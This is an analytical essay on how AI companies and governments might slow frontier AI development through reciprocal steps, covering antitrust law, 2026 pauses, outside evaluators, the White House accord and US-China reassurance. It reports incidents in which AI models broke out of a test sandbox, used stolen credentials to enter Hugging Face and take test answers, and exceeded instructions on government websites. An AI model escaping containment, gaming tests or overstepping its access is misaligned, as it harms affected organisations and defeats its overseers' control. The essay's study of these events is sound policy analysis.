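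On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over their calls for a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that Amodei's essay of 12 September and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

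The plaintiffs' case looks weak on those facts, because the executives endorsed a general aim without agreeing on dates, amounts or models. The same vagueness made their replies nearly useless as reciprocation. If Altman had promised to delay OpenAI's next training run for exactly as long as Anthropic delayed its own, that would have been much closer to what Osgood wanted, but also much better evidence for the plaintiffs.

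The table compares several ways companies might come to slow down. The ratings for invitations and threats to resume are inferences from the older cases.

| How the slowdown happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down for its own stated reasons | Little |
| A rival notices and decides for itself to slow down too | Low, unless other evidence points to an agreement |
| The first company invites rivals to respond in any way they like | Uncertain, because the invitation could be such evidence |
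| The first company says it will resume unless rivals match it | Higher, because this resembles Valassis's offer |
| Each company signs a separate contract with one auditor, who can trigger pauses | Substantial, though easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| The companies agree to pause together | Severe, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| A law orders them all to pause | Almost none |

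Osgood's advice still holds up surprisingly well at the beginning. A company can announce a step, give its own safety reasons for it and carry it out whatever its rivals do. Asking only for a response "in some form" is also safer than proposing terms. Addressing the invitation to governments and the public would be safer still, although a rival might then be less likely to feel that it had been asked to respond.

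The later rules are harder to follow because a plaintiff could describe GRIT's growing steps and proportionate retaliation as two companies trading restrictions and punishing cheats. Bidgood and Revill's advice to talk to the rival privately first is sensible for governments, which can negotiate without worrying about the Sherman Act, but it could be disastrous for two competing companies. As Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defection, also help prove that an agreement exists. The same evaluators could work inside two companies more safely if they only reported what had happened and could not trigger a pause.

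In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Washington's response was mostly hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The idea had some support in Congress, where senators had tried earlier in 2026 to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense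 bill*.

Official guidance seems more achievable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026.

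A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, which would be a good way to test the wording of an invitation before publishing it. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that this is more burdensome than relying on general guidance, and the department's approval would not stop subscribers from suing.

Sharing safety information is easier to defend under antitrust law than a pause. A 2015 law already exempts the exchange of information about cybersecurity threats, and Felstead thinks it might cover some AI safety research. Another law protects joint research from per se condemnation but excludes agreements to restrict output. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). This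 is another reason for a first mover to begin with incident reports and evaluators.

### Do reversible steps prove anything?

If a company can undo a step whenever it likes, a rival may reasonably doubt that the step is evidence of good faith. An untrustworthy company could announce a delay, enjoy the praise and return to full speed as soon as its rival relaxed. The usual reply is that many small steps build a record that is harder to fake than a promise.

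The objection applies to promises but not to time already lost. A company that ends a three-week delay after two weeks avoids losing the third week but can't recover the first two. Its rival can count those two weeks as a real sacrifice and give no credit for the rest of the delay until it happens.

Still, small steps build a convincing record slowly, and perhaps not before it is needed. In the earlier example of repeated delays, a company had to sacrifice about four weeks before its rival trusted it enough to hold back. If each 14-day wait before using a new model sets the company back three days, that takes nine or ten waits. A company that finishes a new model every two months would need more than a year and a half. If each wait set it back seven days, it would need only four waits, or eight months.

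Reversibility can make a company's record more informative because it gives the company a chance to cheat. Suppose a competitor releases a much better model halfway through a delay. If a binding contract prevents the company from resuming, its continued restraint reveals little about what it wants. Restraint is much better evidence when the company is free to resume. For illustration, suppose 70% of trustworthy companies would keep to the delay, but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would. A rival that put the chance that the company is trustworthy at 40% should then raise it to 70% after seeing it keep to the delay, which is enough for the rival to cooperate in the assurance game.

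An uneventful delay is much weaker evidence, because the company had no particular reason to break it. This also doesn't entirely answer Wheeler's worry about patient cheats.

A reversal also becomes part of the public record, as Anthropic found when it dropped its commitment to pause. The first mover can reduce this danger by giving each step an end date. If it announces a delay from 1 March to 22 March, it can start training on 22 March without breaking its word, and then decide whether to take another step. It also doesn't have to threaten to resume unless its rivals slow down. Such a threat would make the announcement look more like Valassis's.

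## Did rivals reciprocate when AI companies moved first in 2026?

There is still no clear case of one leading AI company slowing down because another had. Between July and early December 2026, these companies paused training, let in outside evaluators, signed an accord at the White House and delayed a new model. They often responded to each other with statements, and OpenAI partly followed Anthropic in letting in evaluators. But several moves that look like reciprocation had other likely causes, and the dates are often enough to identify them.

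### The summer pauses

The sequence began with an accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the just-released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to Nolan, the models broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own experiment. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

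The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, soon after this news. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They didn't promise to do anything themselves, so rivals had nothing to match. The statement may still have helped a little, because Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, signed it alongside Amodei and Pachocki. Each company's leaders could now see that senior people at the others shared their worry, which in an assurance game is a reason to trust a rival slightly more.

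The date of OpenAI's first pause is unclear. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it on 18 August, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places it in July. If Condon is right, a two-week pause would have ended by mid-August, before ABC's report, and rivals who heard about it only then could not easily have matched it.

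OpenAI may also have had little choice. Several outside experts told Fortune that the attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. The company had promised to stop development at that threshold until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that the attack crossed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused that summer after incidents of their own, not to match the other's restraint. The government had also forced some restraint on both. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

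OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a large advance in science, coding and cybersecurity that raised the standard its rivals had to meet. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for restraint, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios).

### Nine hours in September

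Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" at 10 a.m. on Saturday, 12 September. He proposed three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, whatever others did.

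Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. He said AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought a more capable group of agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack on a much larger scale within six to 12 months. He urged every frontier company to behave as if the attack had happened to it. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weaker ones available then, but he thought an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

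This was a promising start by Osgood's standards, because Amodei announced a general policy and a first step that did not depend on a response. However, he asked governments to require other companies to match the step, while Osgood wanted the rival to choose its response freely. Amodei also set limits in advance, saying that pacing would not mean halting training and that the democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China. These limits protect the first mover, as Osgood advised, but they also gave rivals reason not to expect a very large concession.

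According to Berkowitz, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay an hour after it was published, although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. All three were plainly responding to Amodei, but their statements were too vague to commit them to anything.

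Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 became public the same day, but it is weak evidence that he was backing up his words. He had given the interview on Friday, the day before Amodei published, so he wasn't responding to the essay unless he had seen it early. OpenAI also had other ways to raise money, and by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Altman meant the postponement as an example to others, Anthropic did the opposite and listed its shares two months later.

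Anthropic's promise on evaluators got the best response. Its main rival, OpenAI, began to make a comparable concession, though neither company had to slow down to do so.

### A second pause and an accord

On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, they took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Within hours, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months.

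Condon quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The announcement came 13 days after Amodei's essay but only hours after OpenAI's own disclosure, which is a much more obvious cause. OpenAI tied its return to better safeguards and didn't ask its rivals to do anything, so unlike Gorbachev's pause, this one did not depend on reciprocation. The open-ended wording also made the pause difficult to match, because a rival could not tell whether it would last five days or five weeks.

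President Trump reacted by saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he gathered the industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signers were Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

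1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the results and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

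The third layer overlaps with Amodei's proposal, and he later cited the accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. But this layer is weaker than his proposal because it does not require an outside auditor to have continuing, employee-like access. A company could satisfy all four layers without slowing development. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a range of new products designed to work more independently of their users.

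Still, the accord is the only move of 2026 that Google, Meta and xAI all joined alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and seemed to think little more was needed. Graduated reciprocation depends on further steps, and a government that thinks the companies have already done enough has less reason to help them take those steps.

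### What Anthropic's evaluators found

Anthropic gave METR's team the promised access within five weeks of its September commitment. Its 15 October announcement mentioned both that commitment and the accord, so by then Anthropic was carrying out both a unilateral step and a collective one. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

METR's evaluators had gone into Anthropic partly so that they could one day confirm a slowdown. In its first results, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Anthropic had called for a slower pace, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

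That reflects well on the arrangement. A company that wanted evaluators only for show would not have chosen this finding, so its publication makes future favourable verdicts from METR more believable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) showed similar independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

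Rivals could not check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since helping competitors go faster would defeat the purpose of pacing, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. METR freely published its overall conclusions and described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so a rival could learn that Anthropic had sped up but not inspect the best evidence for it.

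### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed the first substantial slowdown that was not prompted by an accident. He wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he explains why. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

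Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. METR's estimate suggests that six weeks is a bigger sacrifice now than it would have been a year ago. If Anthropic now develops its models twice as fast as it did then, six weeks of lost work would equal about 12 weeks of work in late 2025.

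However, the delay applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o3. Anthropic partly addressed this concern by moving more than 100 technical employees from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Chips can go back to training in a day, but capability research can't recover the weeks those employees spend on safety.

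On the forum LessWrong, a reader called Archimedes soon asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public deception. A whistleblower could reveal a secret run, but might have nothing to report if Anthropic had only presented a natural gap in its schedule as a delay. To check for that, METR would have to see the plans Anthropic made before it decided on the delay.

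RogerDearnaley, in the same discussion, thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long during the autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay left the two companies in roughly the same relative position, and Anthropic lost ground mainly to Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers. This made the delay safer for Anthropic, but also weaker evidence that it would hold back if OpenAI were moving at full speed.

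Rivals could not match the delay from the beginning, because Anthropic disclosed it on the last day of the month in which pretraining should have started. The announcement of a 14-day wait gave them a better chance to reciprocate. Anthropic said that after training each model that "advances the frontier", it would start waiting two weeks before using the model for research into more capable successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers the wait experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, but competitors can at least adopt the same rule from the same starting point.

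Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks, and a one-day rise can have many causes, but investors clearly did not punish the company for slowing down. That should encourage anyone thinking of following. It also makes the delay a weaker signal, because a company that cared only about its share price might now do the same.

### The response so far

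OpenAI published its proposal for "evolving limits" on superintelligence the same day. It probably wasn't a reply to Anthropic, because Pachocki had published the main idea eight days earlier. It also wasn't an act of restraint, since Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and offered rules for everyone to adopt together. Osgood would have seen this as an offer to negotiate, which each side can discuss for months without slowing down.

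On 1 December, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, raised the question of whether any other company would follow. By 5 December, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had shown no sign of a matching delay, but five days is a very short time to judge by. Eisenhower took five months to join Khrushchev's moratorium on nuclear tests in 1958, and an AI company would need to consult its directors, its largest investors and probably its antitrust lawyers.

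Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing new models. Google released its Gemini 4 models in October. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 while postponing the pretraining of their successor. The companies may have done most of the training for these models before September, so the releases do not prove that nobody had slowed down.

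The table gives rough judgements of each move.

| Move | Did the company announce it first? | What did it cost? | Could outsiders check it? | Did rivals match it in deeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, 28 July | It contained no step | Almost nothing | Yes, the names were public | There was no deed to match |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Apparently not | About two weeks of some training | Not easily | Anthropic paused too, but after its own incidents |
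| Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, 12 September | Yes | Staff time and unwelcome findings | Yes, METR publishes its conclusions | Partly, by OpenAI |
| Endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis, 12 September | They contained no step | Almost nothing | Yes, but only the words | There was no deed to match |
| OpenAI's postponed listing | Yes | Later access to public investors | Yes | No, Anthropic listed in November |
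| OpenAI's second pause, 25 September | No, it took effect at once | An unknown amount of training | Not easily | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | Yes | The cost of audits and oversight | Partly, through outside auditors | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | No, it disclosed the delay afterwards | At least six weeks, and the work of over 100 staff | Only with help from someone inside | Not yet |
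| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Some research time after each new model | Only with help from someone inside | Not yet |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November | It proposed future rules | Nothing until others agree | Partly, if companies publish their figures | Anthropic published figures of its own |

No move in the table does well in every column. The moves that outsiders could check most easily slowed development only a little, while the two that set Anthropic back the most are among the hardest to check. The January stage of Anthropic's delay set it back more than any other step that year. Anthropic could make that stage one of the more credible moves, without giving up anything more, if METR publicly confirmed that pretraining had not started and Anthropic gave a few days' notice before starting it.

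### How well did Anthropic follow Osgood's rules?

Nobody at Anthropic appears to have said that the company was using GRIT, but its moves from September onwards resemble it enough to compare the two. Anthropic announced a general policy before taking the costly steps, and it took them without waiting for others. The steps also varied: access for evaluators, a change in what its staff worked on, a late training run and a rule about how it uses new models. A sceptic would find it hard to explain such a range by, say, a shortage of chips.

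Anthropic did less well on timing and on the invitation. Its first step barely delayed development and its second delayed it by six weeks, although the only responses in between were OpenAI's promise on evaluators and a voluntary accord. Osgood would have kept the second step small until a rival had done more. Anthropic might reply that the danger was growing too fast for a slow exchange. That is a fair defence of the delay as safety policy, but it doesn't make the delay easier for rivals to match.

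The invitation was mainly to legislators. Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following a five-part framework for future law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. So Anthropic was demonstrating to Congress that a company could operate under such rules. It was also Congress that responded to the monitoring in Kazakhstan. Competitors could learn from the essay what Anthropic wanted the law to require, but not which voluntary act Anthropic would consider an adequate response.

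Osgood also wanted a record of kept promises. In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause, so its record in this exchange effectively starts in September. It has since delivered the evaluators. In January, rivals will be able to see whether it waits to start pretraining until it has made the improvements it said it needed.

### Did the companies respond to each other?

Amodei's explanation for why rivals copy good behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top", doesn't depend on trust. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

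This differs from Osgood's mechanism because it changes the rival's payoffs as well as its beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side gets 3 for matching its rival's restraint and 4 for exploiting it. Suppose any company that holds back gains an extra *b* from recruits and customers. If *b* is more than 1, matching restraint becomes better than exploiting it, and the companies are in an assurance game. If *b* is more than 2, a company does better by holding back even while its rival races, because *b* exceeds the 2 it would get from racing too.

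Using evaluators is a good way to compete for recruits, who like them, and it takes little development time. A six-week delay would need a much larger recruiting benefit to justify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but doubts that it outweighs the drawbacks. He argues that Anthropic also encourages others to race by staying at the front to set an example, and he thinks even the best practices it spreads are "woefully inadequate". He adds that applicants may praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

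Neither trust nor competition for staff is needed to explain the two OpenAI pauses. Amodei's essay may also have contributed little to the one in September. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the essay raised the chance that OpenAI would pause after its agents misbehaved on government websites from 80% to 90%. The essay would then account for only one in nine such pauses, since the other eight would have happened anyway. It would account for most of them only if, without it, OpenAI would probably have kept training right after disclosing the incidents.

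The accidents also affected companies that had not caused the worst of them. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had reported a testing incident. By the end of September, three of the accord's six signatories had made such disclosures. These companies had good reason to want better controls whatever their competitors did.

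Public alarm and the threat of law probably explain the endorsements of 12 September better than a sudden growth in trust. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act, and Senator Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Four companies that had feuded for years could agree within nine hours because they all faced the same threat and none had to rely on the others. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic was the one to offer something concrete.

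Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain. It followed no accident, and no rival's restraint seems to have prompted it. The timing fits a political motive rather well, because the delay is due to end in January, just as a new Congress takes its seats, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI. But METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed, published less than four weeks before the essay, would also have given a worried company good reason to slow down. Outsiders can't separate these motives by looking at one decision.

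The exchange over loss figures was still the clearest of the autumn, because Kaplan said what he was responding to. A slowdown would be much easier to identify as reciprocation if the company slowing down also said what it was responding to.

The next move by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI may therefore be more informative than another pause at OpenAI, which has had so many accidents that they would be the obvious explanation for any halt. Suppose one of those three delayed a training run, let an evaluator confirm the delay and cited Anthropic's example. If the company had had no recent accident and no new law was in force, the delay would be hard to explain as anything but a response to Anthropic.

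## Could the United States and China slow AI by matching each other's steps?

If Google or Meta followed Anthropic's example, it would show that American companies can respond to each other's restraint. But DeepSeek and Alibaba could carry on as before, and the US government would be unlikely to tolerate a long slowdown at home while they did. A lasting slowdown would need both governments to take part. They have an additional reason to distrust each other, because each may fear that the other will use advanced AI to threaten its survival.

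### A promise about use instead of speed

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could calm that fear even if it developed AI at full speed. They start from the possibility that the United States will build AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work well before any other country does. Some strategists think this would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. For example, it might design weapons that made a rival's nuclear forces useless.

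Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible. But if Chinese leaders believed that the United States would soon be able to destroy their state, they might start a preventive war, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange.

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would commit not to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained the means to do so easily. They deliberately exclude proposals to slow AI development or preserve a balance of power. A country could therefore show this kind of restraint while racing to develop AI, or slow down while still intending to dominate its rivals once it had the means.

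Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance would serve the United States' own interests, since a war with a near-equal would do the country extreme harm even if it won. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

In their model, let *V* be what the rival loses if the United States crushes it, *c* what it loses by starting a preventive war, and *p* the probability that the United States will crush it if it waits. The rival keeps the peace only if *pV* is no more than *c*. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 20, it keeps the peace only if *p* is 20% or less.

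The rival's uncertainty matters because *p* depends on several doubtful steps. A decisive advantage has to be possible, the United States has to get it first, and an American government has to use it for conquest. The table's figures are invented, and each probability assumes the previous step has happened.

| What the rival believes | Advantage is possible | United States gets it first | United States uses it | Overall risk (*p*) |
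|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of American dominance | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| The same, after American signals of restraint | 100% | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 80% | 60% | 24% |
| Uncertain, after the same signals | 50% | 80% | 45% | 18% |
| Uncertain, after an American slowdown | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% |

Uncertainty lets the same signals prevent a war that they would otherwise fail to prevent. This is Patell and Guest's main reason for hope, because it means the United States doesn't have to convince its rival completely. It may also need to reassure its rival only for a while, if the rival expects to catch up later. However, uncertainty helps only if the rival would otherwise expect the worst. If American development were less threatening than Beijing imagined, secrecy about it would make Beijing more afraid than openness would.

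The last row shows that a slowdown could contribute by making American dominance less likely. A promise about use makes conquest less likely if the United States becomes dominant anyway.

### What would make the promise believable?

A promise of this kind has to hold even after power shifts enormously. Patell and Guest find that sunk costs can't make it credible, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack. It would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful government would, wait until it had the advantage and then use it. Instalment costs can't make the promise credible either, for the same reason.

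Tied hands, meaning a promise that carries a penalty if broken, could work in principle, but the penalty would have to exceed the gain from domination. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States, and even a vast sum of money could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

The American government might also change its mind. Under the threshold above, a sincere promise fails to reassure a rival that sees more than a 20% chance that a peaceful American government will have turned aggressive by the time the United States gains the advantage. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, so a rival could easily have that much doubt.

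Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would be too weak alone. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert operations. The details would matter a lot. For example, an unsuccessful 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-run attack, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

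Their most interesting idea is for the United States to deposit a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control, while American companies keep using them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips would stay abroad indefinitely, so an aggressive government couldn't wait to get them back before attacking. It might try to take them by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

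The strongest guarantee would be AI that refused to help with conquest, whoever asked. Nobody knows how to make a model refuse every such request, prove that no unrestricted copy exists, or ensure that its successors will refuse too. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to their more ambitious proposals today.

In one respect, a slowdown requires less trust than a promise about how the United States would use AI. A slowdown postpones the moment when the United States could dominate China, while the promise requires China to trust whoever is president when that moment comes. But the promise would still matter after the slowdown ended. The two would work best together, with some of the extra time used to make the promise more credible.

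### What the two governments have signalled

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI accidents but have not agreed to slow development. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in wording, with the White House calling the subject "super intelligence". Both governments planned the next exchange for November.

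This hotline could be very useful in an emergency. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American company, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. China might mistake the accident for an attack, and the United States would need a quick way to explain. But two governments determined to race would want such a channel too, so agreeing to it reveals little about their willingness to slow down. Using it could reveal more. For example, the United States might report an embarrassing incident that China hadn't noticed, which an untrustworthy government would prefer to hide.

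The rest of the summit provided a modest basis for reciprocity. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications but extended their trade truce by only two months. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Trump and Xi planned to meet twice more before the end of the year. Regular meetings give each side a chance to respond to the other's last step, but a two-month truce leaves little time for a strategy that depends on patience.

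Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissals of the danger of AI with Xi's view that AI must develop under human control. Xi's statement doesn't commit China to slowing down, because a government can endorse human control while building AI as fast as it can.

Trump has sent mixed signals since the summit. Basu summed up the president's terms for American companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving its voluntary accord legal force. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump accepted the idea of "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Matched steps would be compatible with that condition. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign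 leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which gave Beijing little reason to expect such regulation from the United States.

Washington's most costly signals are its export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes these measures as a "choke point" effort that drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. American chip makers lose sales because of the controls, which gives Beijing good reason to believe that Washington is serious about staying ahead, the opposite of reassurance.

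Osgood's strategy allows a first mover to keep its strength, so the United States could slow down without lifting its chip controls. Amodei recommends roughly this combination of international coordination on safety and firm chip controls. But in Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Chinese officials who read both statements could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants China to slow down and stay behind.

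Another dispute concerns distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

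Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Washington sees the practice as a sign that China will exploit whatever openness it finds, and might exploit a slowdown too. Beijing may see the accusation as an attempt to close one of the few routes around the chip controls. Each side can take the dispute as evidence that the other is untrustworthy.

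### How American restraint looks from China

Calls to slow down began before Amodei's September essay. In a 4 June report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic asked for a way to slow or pause frontier development. It said that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint one, and that developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is a detailed, sceptical Chinese response to that report. Its authors work at an AI governance research centre and don't speak for the Chinese government. They focus on the timing of Anthropic's call for a pause, which came three days after it filed confidentially for a public share offering and five days before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They suspect that the warnings also advertised Anthropic's technology to investors,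 and that a pause would protect the company from newer competitors.

The Fudan authors are equally suspicious of Anthropic's ties to the American government. They cite reports that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let its models conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons, but the Fudan authors object that these limits mainly protect Americans and leave foreign intelligence work largely unrestricted.

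Many of their arguments come from the United States. They quote David Sacks, American technology analysts and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, and they mention Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing". So when Americans attack each other's motives, they also give Chinese readers reasons to distrust any offer to slow down.

Anthropic's later six-week delay, disclosed after its share launch, partly answers this criticism because it went beyond asking others to stop. But the delay did not address the security ties, and the Fudan authors also have a broader reason for doubt. They think that governments now treat fast AI development as a national security need and that no state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily.

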